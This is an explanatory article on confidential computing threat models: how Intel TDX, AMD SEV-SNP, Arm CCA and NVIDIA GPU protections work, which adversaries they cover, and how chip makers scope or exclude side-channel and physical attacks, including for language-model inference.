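# Threat models for confidential computing: hostile hosts, hostile networks and machine-learning workloads

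## What does confidential computing protect, and how?

Confidential computing lets a program run on somebody else's computer without the computer's owner being able to read or alter the program's data. To protect the data, the processor encrypts the program's memory, restricts what other software can do to it, and can sign a statement of which program it started. Cloud customers use confidential computing for private data analytics, financial applications and, increasingly, language models. Meta uses it to summarize WhatsApp messages, aiming to prevent both the cloud provider and Meta itself from seeing them, as Lee, Wang and colleagues describe in *OTRO* (2026).

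### Why encrypted disks and connections are not enough

A cloud machine usually runs several customers' virtual machines at once, each behaving like a separate computer with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor creates these virtual machines and divides processor time and memory among them. The hypervisor and the cloud operator's other software make up the host. The software running inside a protected virtual machine is the guest.

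Disk encryption protects data at rest, and TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, protects data in transit. Neither protects data in use, because a processor needs unencrypted values to compute with. An ordinary virtual machine therefore keeps its working data in memory as plaintext, and the hypervisor, which manages that memory, can read all of it, as can anyone who has broken into the hypervisor.

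Homomorphic encryption avoids this problem mathematically, by allowing computation on data that stays encrypted throughout. However, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts its overhead at up to 10,000 times, with even simple image classifiers taking minutes, which is too slow for a chatbot.

Confidential computing processes data as plaintext, but only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), where the hardware keeps everyone else out. The Confidential Computing Consortium, in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), requires that outsiders be unable to view or change the data in a TEE, or change the code that handles it. "Outsiders" includes the host, its administrators, the owner of the building and anyone else with physical access to the machine. The definition does not require the host to keep the program running, so the host can stop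 it at any time.

Confidential computing still requires trust in the components that enforce its protection. These components form the trusted computing base (TCB), which is everything that must behave correctly for the protection to hold.

### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the older of the two main designs, protects one process or part of one in a region called an enclave. An enclave has no operating system, so the program must leave the enclave whenever it reads a file. Each time, the processor has to save the enclave's state and clear its caches. SGX also has limited protected memory, and a program that needs more slows down badly.

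A confidential virtual machine (CVM) protects the whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), AMD's is SEV-SNP, and Arm's is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). Chrapek and colleagues left Arm out of their 2025 measurements because its trusted execution environments (TEEs) were not widely available from the big cloud providers.

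A CVM runs ordinary Linux software more or less unchanged, but its TCB is bigger because the customer relies on an entire guest operating system, where an enclave might need only a thin library. Neither is always faster. On one processor socket, Chrapek and colleagues measured overheads of about 5 to 6% for the language model Llama 2 in SGX and 6 to 11% in TDX. Across two sockets, TDX overheads rose to between 12 and 24%, while SGX overheads reached as much as 230%, mostly because SGX presents the memory of both sockets as a single pool, so data can end up far from the core that needs it. This is a serious drawback for enclaves running large models, which need a lot of memory.

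Intel's 2020 white paper on TDX lists the components in the trusted computing base (TCB) of a confidential virtual machine (CVM) as the processor, a piece of Intel-signed software called the TDX module, some signed loading code and a small enclave that signs reports. It treats the BIOS, the host, the attached devices and the administrator as untrusted. AMD's 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP makes a similar division and counts the guest itself as fully trusted, so the hardware does not stop the guest's own software from leaking data.

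### Memory encryption

The encryption engine sits between the processor's caches and the memory bus. It encrypts data on the way out to the memory modules, while data inside the chip stays in plaintext. Each guest has its own key, which the processor generates and software cannot read. Somebody who steals a memory module, or a hypervisor that manages to read a guest's memory directly, gets at most ciphertext.

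This encryption is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. As Intel (2026) explains in a technical paper on its memory protections, the inputs are the key, the data and the address. The same data therefore looks different when encrypted at two different addresses, but identical each time it is written to the same address. The processor encrypts in blocks of 16 bytes. If a block holds only a yes-or-no answer, an observer who can watch the ciphertext will see it alternate between two values. Once the observer learns what one of those values means, they can read every later answer. Intel describes such an attacker as building a dictionary. Mixing in fresh random bytes at every write would help, but would require extra memory to store them.

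Encryption also doesn't stop an attacker without the key from overwriting a guest's ciphertext. The guest will decrypt the result into garbage and perhaps act on it. Protection against such changes is called integrity. Some Intel processors offer cryptographic integrity as an option. The processor uses a secret key to compute a 28-bit authentication code for each 64-byte line of memory when it writes the line, and checks the code when it reads the line back.

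An attacker who can access the memory can still save an old line with its code, wait until the guest has written something newer, and put the old pair back. The code covers the ciphertext, the address and a few status bits, but no version number, so the check passes and the guest reads stale data. A guarantee that memory returns the latest value is called freshness. In April 2026 Intel stated that neither of its two memory modes prevents this kind of replay by a physical attacker. Both are meant to prevent it by a software attacker, through access control.

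### Control over page mappings

A computer allocates memory in pages, typically of 4 kilobytes. In a virtual machine, every address goes through two translations. The guest's own tables translate a program's address into what the guest treats as a physical address, and a second set of tables translates that into a real location in memory. The hypervisor normally controls the second set, which lets it interfere with data it cannot decrypt. It could map two guest pages to the same location, so that writing to one corrupts the other. It could also move a page to a different location between two reads, so that some of what the guest wrote seems to disappear.

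AMD's Reverse Map Table has one entry for every page of memory that a guest might use, recording who owns the page and at which guest address it belongs. The processor checks the table on every write and whenever a guest reads its private memory. The hypervisor can still assign pages, but a newly assigned page is unvalidated, and only the guest can mark it as validated.

In AMD's example, a guest has validated address A, which maps to location X. A malicious hypervisor then prepares location Y for the same address and redirects A to it. When the guest next accesses A, the processor finds that Y is unvalidated and raises an exception. Because the guest had already validated A, the exception is evidence of an attack. The scheme depends on the guest never validating the same address twice, which the guest software must ensure because the hardware does not.

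The table's own entries protect the memory it sits in, so something else has to set it up first. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) describes how AMD gives this job to a security co-processor that sits beside the main cores. The co-processor also protects pages that the host moves out to disk, attaching an authentication tag and checking it when they come back.

Intel takes the second set of tables out of the hypervisor's control. The TDX module keeps these tables, called Secure Extended Page Tables, in memory encrypted with the guest's key. To add or remove a page, the hypervisor has to call the module, which rejects any request that would assign one location to two guests or two addresses. The module also saves a guest's registers and wipes them before returning the processor to the host. AMD encrypts the registers at the same point.

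The two designs differ in what a hypervisor sees when it reads a guest's private memory. In AMD's 2020 design, the table does not check the hypervisor's reads, on the grounds that they return only ciphertext. On TDX, such a read returns a fixed pattern that contains no ciphertext. The difference matters because a deterministic cipher can reveal a lot to someone who watches the ciphertext over time. A TDX host can still overwrite a guest's private memory, but the overwritten line loses its ownership mark and the guest's next read of it fails.

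### Remote attestation

These protections help customers only if they can tell a protected machine from an ordinary one whose operator falsely claims it is protected. Remote attestation lets them do this.

When a guest starts on an AMD machine, the hypervisor supplies the first pages of the guest's memory. These pages hold boot code and should hold no secrets, since they arrive unencrypted. The security co-processor loads them and computes a cryptographic hash, called the measurement, of their contents, addresses and types, so changing one byte of the boot code changes the measurement.

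At any later point, the guest can request a report from the co-processor over a protected channel. The report includes the measured identity, details of the platform, and a block of data that the guest chooses, often the hash of a public key so that others can send the guest secrets. Tying that key securely to a live network connection is a separate problem. The co-processor signs the report with a key derived from a secret fused into the chip and from the version numbers of the trusted firmware. A machine running old firmware cannot be mistaken for an updated one, because it would derive a different key.

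Intel splits attestation into two steps. The processor first produces a report with an authentication code that only the same machine can check. The guest then sends the report through the host to a signing enclave, which verifies the code and turns the report into a signed "quote" with a chain of certificates leading back to Intel. The host cannot change the report without invalidating the code. Intel also provides extra registers in which the guest can record software that it loads after starting.

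A valid signature shows only that a genuine chip started software with a particular hash. Whoever checks the hash must decide whether to trust that software, and the hash means little unless somebody has inspected the source code and can show that it produces the same binary. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a reference design for protected AI services, recommends a fully reproducible build so that each party can compile the code and compare results.

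### One request, from prompt to reply

A chatbot can run in a CVM with an attached graphics processor (GPU), the arrangement that Lee and colleagues study. Before any user connects, the guest must load the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. The weights are encrypted in cloud storage, and a key management service holds the key. In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, the guest sends this service an attestation report containing a temporary public key. The service checks the report, encrypts the weight key so that only this guest can decrypt it, and sends it to the guest. The guest then decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for the GPU and loads them.

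Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service in which the user's software checks the attestation result, then encrypts the prompt with keys created inside the TEE. The load balancer and the host pass along the ciphertext, which only the guest can decrypt.

The model takes numbers as input, so the guest next converts the text into numbers with a program called the tokenizer, which runs on the CPU. The tokenizer splits each word into characters, then repeatedly joins neighboring pieces according to a fixed table of merges until no more merges apply. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the word "BPE" becomes two tokens, "B" (with the space before it) and "PE". The table entries the tokenizer looks up depend on what the user wrote.

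The guest then encrypts the token numbers with a key it has agreed on with the GPU and places them in a bounce buffer, a stretch of unprotected memory that the GPU can reach. The GPU decrypts them and runs the model. Its memory now holds the weights, the prompt's tokens, the intermediate results and the KV cache, which stores results computed for earlier tokens so they can be reused. The memory of NVIDIA's H100 is unencrypted, but Lee and colleagues count it as trusted because it sits inside the GPU package. If several GPUs share the model, data also crosses the links between them. Asad and Grunseid (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the newer Blackwell generation encrypts those links.

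New tokens come back one at a time over the same encrypted route. The guest turns them into text, encrypts the text for the user and sends it.

| Stage | Prompt and reply | Weights | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading the model | None yet | Ciphertext in storage, then plaintext in the guest and the GPU | Key service releases the weight key to the guest |
| Prompt arrives | Ciphertext until it reaches the guest | Plaintext in GPU memory | Guest holds the key that opens the prompt |
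| Tokenizing | Plaintext in the guest | Plaintext in GPU memory | Processor holds the guest's memory key |
| Transfer to the GPU | Ciphertext in the bounce buffer and on the wire | Plaintext in GPU memory | Guest and GPU share a session key |
| Inference | Plaintext in GPU memory | Plaintext in GPU memory | GPU keeps the session key |
| Reply leaves | Ciphertext from GPU to guest, plaintext in the guest, ciphertext to the user | Plaintext in GPU memory | Session key, then the key for the user's connection |

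"Plaintext in the guest" means that the guest's programs can read it; the processor still encrypts it on the way to the memory modules.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a variant in which the user's encrypted connection ends at the service provider, which decrypts the prompt and forwards it to the TEE. This can still protect the weights from the provider, but it does not protect the privacy of the prompt.

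### Side channels

In all of this, the host never reads the guest's plaintext, but it still schedules the guest, allocates its memory and shares the processor's caches with it, and those leave traces. A side channel is an indirect effect of a computation, such as its timing, power draw or memory access pattern, from which an observer can work out secret data. In a cryptographic example from the Confidential Computing Consortium, a program multiplies a point on a curve by a secret number one bit at a time, performing a doubling for each 0 and a doubling and an addition for each 1. The additions take time and power, so someone who measures the processor's power use closely enough can read the secret bit by bit without accessing the memory that holds it. The total running time alone reveals the proportion of 1s. The programmer can fix this by making the program do a dummy addition for every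 0, so that both kinds of bit take the same time and power.

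## Who is the adversary, and what can each kind do?

An attacker has to be close to a processor to measure its power draw with a probe, so a customer needs to worry about this only if a hostile person can reach the machine. Security researchers write such conditions down in a threat model, which has four parts: the adversary's position, such as in the hypervisor or on the network; their capabilities, meaning what they can do and learn from that position; their goal, such as reading a prompt or changing a reply; and the components and people the defender trusts.

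*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses of machine-learning systems, describes adversaries by their goals, knowledge and capabilities. A threat model for confidential computing should also list the adversary's position, because it largely determines the rest. For example, a hypervisor can interrupt a guest, which a stranger on the internet can't do.

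Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of security is often either untestable or trivially false. For example, "This virtual machine is secure" is trivially false because somebody can unplug it, but an experiment could test the claim that "Nobody who controls the hypervisor can read this guest's memory." They also argue that an attack from outside the stated threat model is useful research but does not break the defense, because its designers never promised to stop that attack. This distinction tells a customer whose data leaked whether the designers made a mistake or the customer bought the wrong protection.

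Defenders should also assume that the adversary knows how the defense works. Carlini and colleagues allow a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and the adversary can't extract it by using the system. A guest's memory key passes both tests, as the processor makes a new one for each guest. A language model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it uses, fails the first test because changing it means retraining at least part of the model. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues also point out in *TDXRay* that models fine-tuned from a public one usually keep its vocabulary.

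### A host that controls the hypervisor

The standard adversary has complete control of the hypervisor, and could be a dishonest administrator or an outsider who has broken in. According to Asad, McClurg and Woodhead's *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's design, this adversary can read and write any region of the host's memory, choose which physical pages hold the guest's data, and pause, copy or move the guest. The adversary also controls the disks and network cards that the guest uses.

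A hostile host can intercept interrupts and inject its own. An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor pause its current work, for instance to handle an arriving network packet. When a guest stops for an interrupt, the processor encrypts the guest's registers and hands control to the host's hypervisor, along with a code for the reason. The host therefore learns when and why the guest stopped, but not what it was computing. By stopping the guest often, the host can time small stretches of the guest's work. The extreme case is single-stepping, where the host stops the guest after every instruction. Intel TDX includes a countermeasure against single-stepping.

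If the hardware works as intended, the host cannot read the guest's plaintext, alter guest memory without the guest detecting it, or get a signed attestation report for software that never started.

### A host that also controls the boot firmware

Boot firmware (UEFI, the successor to the BIOS) runs before the hypervisor and configures the machine. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* explains that both count as trusted system software on an ordinary server. In confidential computing, the cloud provider controls both, so the customer has to treat them as hostile.

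An adversary who controls the firmware has more power because some settings can be changed only early in the boot process. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) studied the registers that route memory traffic inside AMD processors. Writes from the running host had no effect, but firmware could still change some of the registers because it ran before AMD's security co-processor locked them. SEV-SNP also still switched on after the researchers replaced part of the motherboard's firmware with their own code.

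This adversary can't change the co-processor's own firmware, which AMD signs. Not everyone who breaks into a hypervisor has this adversary's capabilities, because they would still need to install altered firmware and restart the machine. The cloud provider can do both whenever it likes.

The host has more to tamper with on a machine with a GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) includes an adversary who updates the GPU's firmware, moves the GPU from one guest to another, or alters traffic on its link to the processor.

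### Another tenant

A tenant with a virtual machine on the same processor is a much weaker adversary than the host. They can run any code in their own machine. Because the two machines share caches, they can also time their own memory accesses to see whether the neighbor has pushed their data out of the cache. They cannot schedule the neighbor, interrupt it or remap its pages. A tenant who escapes from their virtual machine and takes over the hypervisor becomes the host adversary, so protections against the host should cover tenants too.

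The hostile tenant may also run in a TEE, where the host can't inspect what it does. *CCX* (2026), a design for running SGX programs on Arm processors, treats every other enclave on the machine as potentially malicious. It also removes Arm's Realm Management Monitor, which normally manages protected virtual machines, from the trusted components, leaving only the hardware and the most privileged firmware.

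AI services have another kind of tenant, who shares the running language model as well as the processor. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) mentions an attack called PromptPeek, in which one user of a service extracts another user's prompt. Memory encryption does not prevent this, because the same guest serves both users.

### An intruder inside the guest

An intruder can enter the guest through its normal interface, for example by sending a malformed request that exploits a bug. *HPCCFA* (2026) considers an adversary who controls the host's operating system and can also use such bugs to redirect the protected program's execution. Researchers often assume that the protected program has no relevant vulnerabilities, as Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) do in *SoK*, a survey of commercial cloud offerings.

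Trusting the software inside the guest is a large assumption, because the processor decrypts memory for whatever runs there. An intruder who compromises a program in the guest can read everything that program can read, which on an AI server may include prompts and weights. The GPU is also exposed, because the guest has full privileges to configure it, as Gu and colleagues note.

The intruder still doesn't get the guest's memory key or access to other guests. AMD also lets customers divide a guest into four privilege levels, so that a break-in at a lower level doesn't necessarily expose code at the highest level.

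Attestation may not reveal the break-in, because the launch measurement covers only the software loaded at the start, which was genuine. *TrustMee* (2026), a system for checking attestation evidence, allows the adversary to run any software in the attested environment, but assumes they can't obtain a signed report that misstates the environment's condition. Schlüter and colleagues forged reports on AMD hardware, which shows that this assumption can fail.

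### An attacker on the network

The usual model of a network attacker comes from Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, who published it in 1983. The attacker controls the whole network and can read, drop, delay, replay or alter any message, or send a new one under somebody else's name. Their only limit is that they cannot break cryptography. Without the right key, they can't forge a signature or learn anything about the contents of an encrypted message.

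Under these assumptions, an attacker who knows {m}ₖ (message m encrypted with key k) and the key that decrypts it can derive m. They can also separate joined messages, join messages they know, and encrypt messages with keys they know. A secret is safe if no sequence of these steps produces it, however many messages the attacker has collected or sent. *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* describes the model as combining assumptions about the encryption scheme and the adversary's capabilities.

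Suppose a guest sends a user its public key so that the user can encrypt a prompt. The attacker intercepts the key and substitutes their own. The user encrypts the prompt with the attacker's key, and the attacker decrypts and reads it, re-encrypts it with the guest's real key and passes it on. The attacker doesn't need to break a cipher, and neither side notices. If the guest puts a hash of its key in the attestation report and the user checks it, this attack fails, because the attacker can't sign a new report containing a different hash.

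The basic Dolev-Yao model does not represent timing or message length. Encrypted traffic reveals both, so a protocol can be secure in this model and still let an eavesdropper estimate how long a chatbot's answer was.

A hostile host has all these powers too, because the guest's network traffic passes through it. An eavesdropper elsewhere on the route has none of the host's other powers, such as interrupting the guest or remapping its memory.

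### Someone with physical access

An attacker with physical access to the machine can attach an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a memory module and observes or alters the signals. If memory is encrypted, the interposer captures ciphertext, and the keys stay inside the processor. The attacker can also disturb the chip's voltage to cause errors, or open the package and probe inside. These attacks vary widely in difficulty. Gu and colleagues exclude probing inside the package for GPUs, partly because it is likely to destroy the chip.

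Asad, McClurg and Woodhead distrust technicians who handle switched-off hardware, but trust whoever houses the running machine not to attack it. In today's clouds, that is usually the same company that runs the hypervisor, so customers have to trust the company not to physically attack the machine even though they distrust it as the hypervisor's operator. AMD keeps to this division. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), it offers no fix for an attack that researchers had demonstrated, because physical attacks are out of scope.

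Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, point out that an attestation report doesn't name the operator hosting the machine, so a customer can't tell whether the guest is in a guarded data center or somebody's garage. They suggest that cloud providers publish the identifiers of their processors so that customers can look up the one in their report. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) also adds evidence of where a guest runs, and relies on trust in the provider to rule out physical tampering.

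*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) gives the adversary full physical control of the machine but assumes they can't forge attestation signatures. That is a strong assumption about someone who can keep the machine in a laboratory for months. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead report that researchers have already extracted the secret behind attestation signatures on AMD's first SEV-SNP chips by chaining firmware flaws.

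### How one assumption changes the result

Three recent attack papers all have a hostile host as the adversary, but their threat models differ in ways that matter.

| | Schlüter and colleagues | Hornetz and colleagues | Jo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | AMD SEV-SNP guest | Intel TDX guest running a language model | Intel TDX guest running a language model |
| Hypervisor control | Required | Required | Required |
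| Boot firmware control | Required | Not needed | Not needed |
| Physical access | None | None | None |
| Sending prompts | Irrelevant | Required | Not available |
| Knowledge of the model | Irrelevant | Vocabulary only | Weights of the base model |
| Goal | Read and change memory, forge reports | Recover prompts | Recover prompts and replies |
| Assumed sound | Hardware, microcode, co-processor firmware, guest image | Guest software, TDX's barrier to direct access | User's encrypted connection, integrity check on the guest's disk |

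The fewer capabilities an attack needs, the more people could carry it out. The attack by Schlüter and colleagues gives the deepest access of the three, but it requires control of the firmware. It shows that a cloud provider could break into an SEV-SNP guest, but not whether someone who had only hacked the running hypervisor could do the same. Schlüter and Shinde's *Staleus* (2026) and Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde's *BreakFAST* (2026) show that such an attacker could, because both attacks need only hypervisor privileges. AMD's threat model treats both the firmware and the hypervisor as untrusted, so all three attacks count as breaks.

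Hornetz and colleagues need to send their own prompts to the service to find where the guest keeps each vocabulary entry. This is easy with a public chatbot, where anybody can open an account, and harder with a company's internal assistant. Jo and colleagues assume that the host can't send prompts but has a copy of the base model's weights, which it uses to work out which tokens would produce the activity it observed. That is realistic if the service runs a published model. If the weights are secret, the host would first have to steal or imitate them, so the attack demonstrates a threat to users' privacy and not to the owner's weights.

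Jo and colleagues compared their attack with earlier ones and found that each needed either query access or the weights. A service with secret weights and a closed list of users would escape every attack in their comparison, though perhaps only because nobody has yet designed an attack on such a service. It would not escape if the host colluded with the company running the service, which may have both query access and the weights.

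### Four parties who distrust each other

An AI service can involve a model owner, who trained the weights; a user, who writes the prompts; a service operator, who runs the chatbot; and a cloud provider, who owns the machines. One company may fill several of these roles. It may also treat itself as an adversary, as Meta does when it tries to keep WhatsApp messages from its own staff.

The model owner wants to hide the weights from the user, the operator and the cloud provider. The user wants to hide prompts and replies from the other three. The operator has to fix faults, send bills and deal with abuse, all of which are easier with access to the prompts. The cloud provider wants to manage its machines freely, for example by moving a running guest to another machine.

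These interests conflict inside the guest, where the weights and the prompts are both in plaintext and the software could leak either. The user wants to inspect that software, but the owner or operator may prefer to keep it private. A user who can't inspect it may be protected from the cloud provider but still has to trust the operator. If the user supplied the software instead, they could copy the weights. The parties therefore need to agree on one program and check its measurement before any of them hands over a secret.

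In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) treat the phone's user as the adversary. They protect a model owner's weights from a user who may have taken over the operating system. They trust the software that runs the language model and a small secure operating system beneath it, but not the other applications in the same TEE, Arm TrustZone. They exclude physical attacks on memory because TrustZone does not encrypt it, which is a notable gap because the user has physical access to the phone.

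Cloud providers sometimes keep more control than the threat model allows. Eisoldt and colleagues found in 2025 that all the major providers kept control of critical parts of the trusted software, and some intervened in attestation. The German certification body gematik requires TEEs for several health-care services, and wants infrastructure providers to be technically unable to build user profiles or access cryptographic keys. Genuine hardware is not enough to show that a service meets this requirement if the customer has to rely on the provider to check the provider's own machine.

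### Why availability is normally excluded

Confidential computing does not guarantee any of these parties that the service will keep running. Encryption can't stop the host from pausing the guest or limiting its memory, or stop the building's owner from switching off the power. *HPCCFA* treats denial of service as trivial for an attacker who controls the host's operating system, and Wang and colleagues exclude it because it does not expose the weights. Customers who need a reliable service need other protections, such as spare machines, a second cloud provider or a contract with penalties.

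The exclusion covers only the interruption itself. A host attacks confidentiality if it pauses a guest to time its next step, and integrity if it restarts the guest from an old copy of its encrypted disk. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* lists such a restart among the host's capabilities. If the guest limits each user to a hundred queries a day and keeps the count on that disk, the restart could return the count to an earlier value.

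## Which attacks do chip makers promise to stop?

Chip makers exclude several attacks, including denial of service and some that are less obvious. Their lists are easiest to compare against the list from the Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation project that includes the large chip and software companies.

The Consortium does not aim for absolute security. It wants to make it no longer "economically or logically viable" for a machine's owner or operator to get at the data in a TEE. Whether an attack is viable depends on the attacker's budget, and the Consortium concedes that governments and some academic institutions may weigh the costs differently. Its 2022 analysis counts these attacks as in scope:

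- software attacks from the host's operating system, hypervisor or BIOS, or from another customer's workload
- attacks on the protocols for attestation and for moving programs and data into the TEE
- attacks on the cryptography, including future ones that use quantum computers
- basic physical attacks, such as removing memory chips to read them, monitoring a bus or plugging a hostile device into a port
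- crude tampering in the supply chain, such as adding a debugging port

It leaves out denial of service, tampering at the chip factory, and physical attacks that need long or invasive access, such as scraping a chip open or probing it with an electron microscope.

The Consortium calls integrity, rollback and replay "grey areas" that some vendors may include and others exclude. It lists side channels as neither in scope nor out of scope. Instead, it treats their absence as an assumption behind the whole scheme, and makes TEE vendors, other software vendors and application developers jointly responsible for preventing them. Bertani, Caraccio and colleagues, in *Confidential Computing*, a survey of the main designs, take this to mean that side channels are out of scope. The Consortium doesn't go that far, since it still gives chip makers part of the responsibility.

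### AMD

For its first two versions, SEV and SEV-ES, AMD assumed a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, which might have bugs but wasn't trying to attack its guests. For SEV-SNP, AMD assumes that the hypervisor is malicious and may conspire with the BIOS, attached devices and other guests. When a guest reads a private page, it should get either the value it last wrote or an exception. This rules out replay, corruption and remapping by software, and AMD lists all three as mitigated in its table of threats. Some other protections, including limits on the interrupts a hypervisor can inject, are optional, so a customer has to make sure they are on.

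The same table marks three kinds of side channel as not mitigated: cache attacks, tracking which memory pages a guest uses, and reading performance counters, which count events inside the processor. For cache attacks, AMD tells programmers to write sensitive code, such as cryptographic libraries, so that it doesn't leak. AMD argues that page tracking and performance counters typically reveal which program is running, and that this matters less than the data. This argument is weak for programs such as tokenizers, whose memory accesses depend on their data.

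AMD promises to protect the data on a memory module that someone removes and reads elsewhere, but it excludes attacks on the memory bus of a running machine. In 2020 it described these attacks as very complex and as needing significant local access and resources. For the memory bus, the table lists only attacks that corrupt memory. It has no row for attacks that just record the traffic, although AMD has since treated those as out of scope too.

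### Intel

In a later revision of its TDX white paper, Intel names two adversaries. One works only through software and could be an administrator, the hypervisor or the BIOS. The other is an insider, such as a technician, who hooks into the memory bus. Intel promises only to improve defenses against "a limited set of techniques" that this insider might use.

Intel was more exact in its April 2026 paper on memory protection. Both of TDX's memory modes should withstand software attackers. Against physical attackers, both offer only "partial" confidentiality. This protection holds if the attacker sees each piece of ciphertext only once, for example by removing a memory module, but not if they can watch it change. The mode with authentication codes, which is the default in the white paper, also offers partial integrity protection against physical attackers, while the other mode offers none.

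Customers can find out which mode a machine uses from Intel's attestation certificates. Cloud providers have a reason to choose the mode with weaker integrity protection, because the stronger one makes memory less reliable. Its authentication codes take up space that would otherwise hold error-correction data.

Neither of Intel's threat tables has a row for side channels. The 2026 paper briefly discusses cache attacks and notes that one of TDX's own defenses can make them more precise, down to a single 64-byte cache line. It refers developers to Intel's programming guidance for mitigations. Google also excluded attacks that leak memory-access patterns from its security review of TDX 1.5, though it acknowledged the risk.

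### Arm and NVIDIA

Arm designs processors that other companies build, so some of its protections depend on the finished chip. Arm's presentation of its threat model (2022) covers a hypervisor, operating system or device that tries to read or change a protected guest's memory, including by remapping it. Guests need to use the available mitigations properly to be safe from known side channels, such as Spectre and Meltdown. Arm says that stopping an attacker who physically probes or replays memory requires additional hardware.

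Arm's design also trusts the most privileged firmware on the machine. Trusted Firmware-A (TF-A) is an implementation of that firmware. Its *Threat Model for TF-A with Arm CCA support* assumes that the firmware and its data stay in on-chip memory, where a probe on the memory bus could not reach them.

NVIDIA makes the broadest promise about physical attacks. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) sets the goal that interposers on PCIe (the link between processor and GPU) and on DDR memory "cannot leak data or code". On PCIe, the GPU and the guest encrypt messages using a value that changes with each one, so the same data never produces the same ciphertext twice. Each side also keeps its own count of messages, so it can detect a replayed message.

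NVIDIA leaves protection of the guest's own memory to the processor vendor, and both Intel and AMD exclude attackers who watch the memory bus of a running machine from their threat models. A customer who buys an NVIDIA GPU for its protection against DDR interposers therefore doesn't get that protection for data in the guest's memory.

The white paper excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. It doesn't discuss cache attacks, but NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters in confidential mode because they could reveal what the GPU is doing. A separate development mode turns them back on.

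### The promises compared

The table combines the Consortium's 2022 list with the positions of AMD (2020), Arm (2022), NVIDIA (2025) and Intel (up to April 2026). "Yes" means the vendor intends to stop the attack, not that it always succeeds.

| Attack | Consortium | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | Arm CCA | NVIDIA GPU-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host reads memory directly | In scope | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
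| Host remaps memory | Grey area | Yes | Yes | Yes | Left to the processor |
| Replay of old data | Grey area | By software only | By software only | By software; physical replay needs extra hardware | Yes, for messages to and from the GPU |
| Malicious firmware | In scope | Yes, for the BIOS | Yes, for the BIOS | Partly; the most privileged firmware is trusted | GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA |
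| Cache and page-fault side channels | Shared responsibility | Cache left to developers; page faults not listed | No | Left to proper use of mitigations | Not discussed |
| Probing the bus of a running machine | In scope | Partial | No | Needs extra hardware | Yes, as a goal |
| Probing inside the chip | Out of scope | Not promised | Not promised | Not promised | No |
| Host denies service | Out of scope | No | No | No | No |

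The largest gap is in bus probing, which the Consortium counts as a basic physical attack and AMD excludes from its threat model. Published comparisons of these threat models need checking against the vendors' papers. For example, Bertani and colleagues mark AMD as not protecting the data in memory chips that an attacker removes and reads, but AMD says it does.

### What exclusion means in practice

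When AMD accepts that a report describes a flaw in SEV-SNP, it assigns the flaw a number in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and releases a fix. For example, AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists microcode updates from July 2025 onward. Attestation reveals the microcode version, so a customer can refuse to send secrets to an unpatched machine.

Chip makers usually respond differently to reports of attacks they have excluded. In September 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with privileged access to the host and physical access to the motherboard could make two memory addresses point to the same location. AMD announced in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, because the attack falls outside the table in the 2020 white paper. That table does list memory aliasing as mitigated, but the entry refers to aliases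 that a hypervisor creates in software.

AMD has answered several side-channel reports in a similar way. SNPeek is a toolkit that measures what a hostile hypervisor can learn from an SEV-SNP guest. In February 2026, AMD classed all of the toolkit's techniques as known, documented and out of scope (*SNPeek*, 2026). It advised developers to use constant-time algorithms, which take the same time whatever the secret is, and to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

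In May, AMD gave the same advice about TDXRay, Hornetz and colleagues' attack on Intel's TDX, and said the attack revealed no new vulnerability in AMD products. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (2026), published the same day, repeated the advice for attacks that use the processor's controls for sharing cache and memory bandwidth. None of the three bulletins came with a patch.

AMD has nevertheless reduced some of the leakage that its threat model excludes. In its SNPeek bulletin, it points to two features of its newer Zen 5 processors. Ciphertext hiding keeps the hypervisor from seeing a guest's encrypted memory, which the 2020 design allowed. Virtualized performance counters keep the hypervisor from using the counters to follow a guest's activity. AMD names no such feature for cache or page-fault tracking. Customers on older processors have only the programming advice.

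There are other exceptions. One attack used the processor's power readings to extract parts of an encryption key. AMD (2026) responded in August 2026 that SEV-SNP already has a setting to restrict the hypervisor's access to those readings. The next day, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) described an attack that could run an intruder's code on the security co-processor. The attack is out of scope because it needs physical access, but AMD had been releasing patches since November 2025 as an extra layer of defense.

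When a chip maker excludes an attack from its threat model, customers can't count on a fix, although they may still get one. Without a fix, the attestation report of a machine exposed to the attack looks as good as it did before.

### Intel's position on bus interposers

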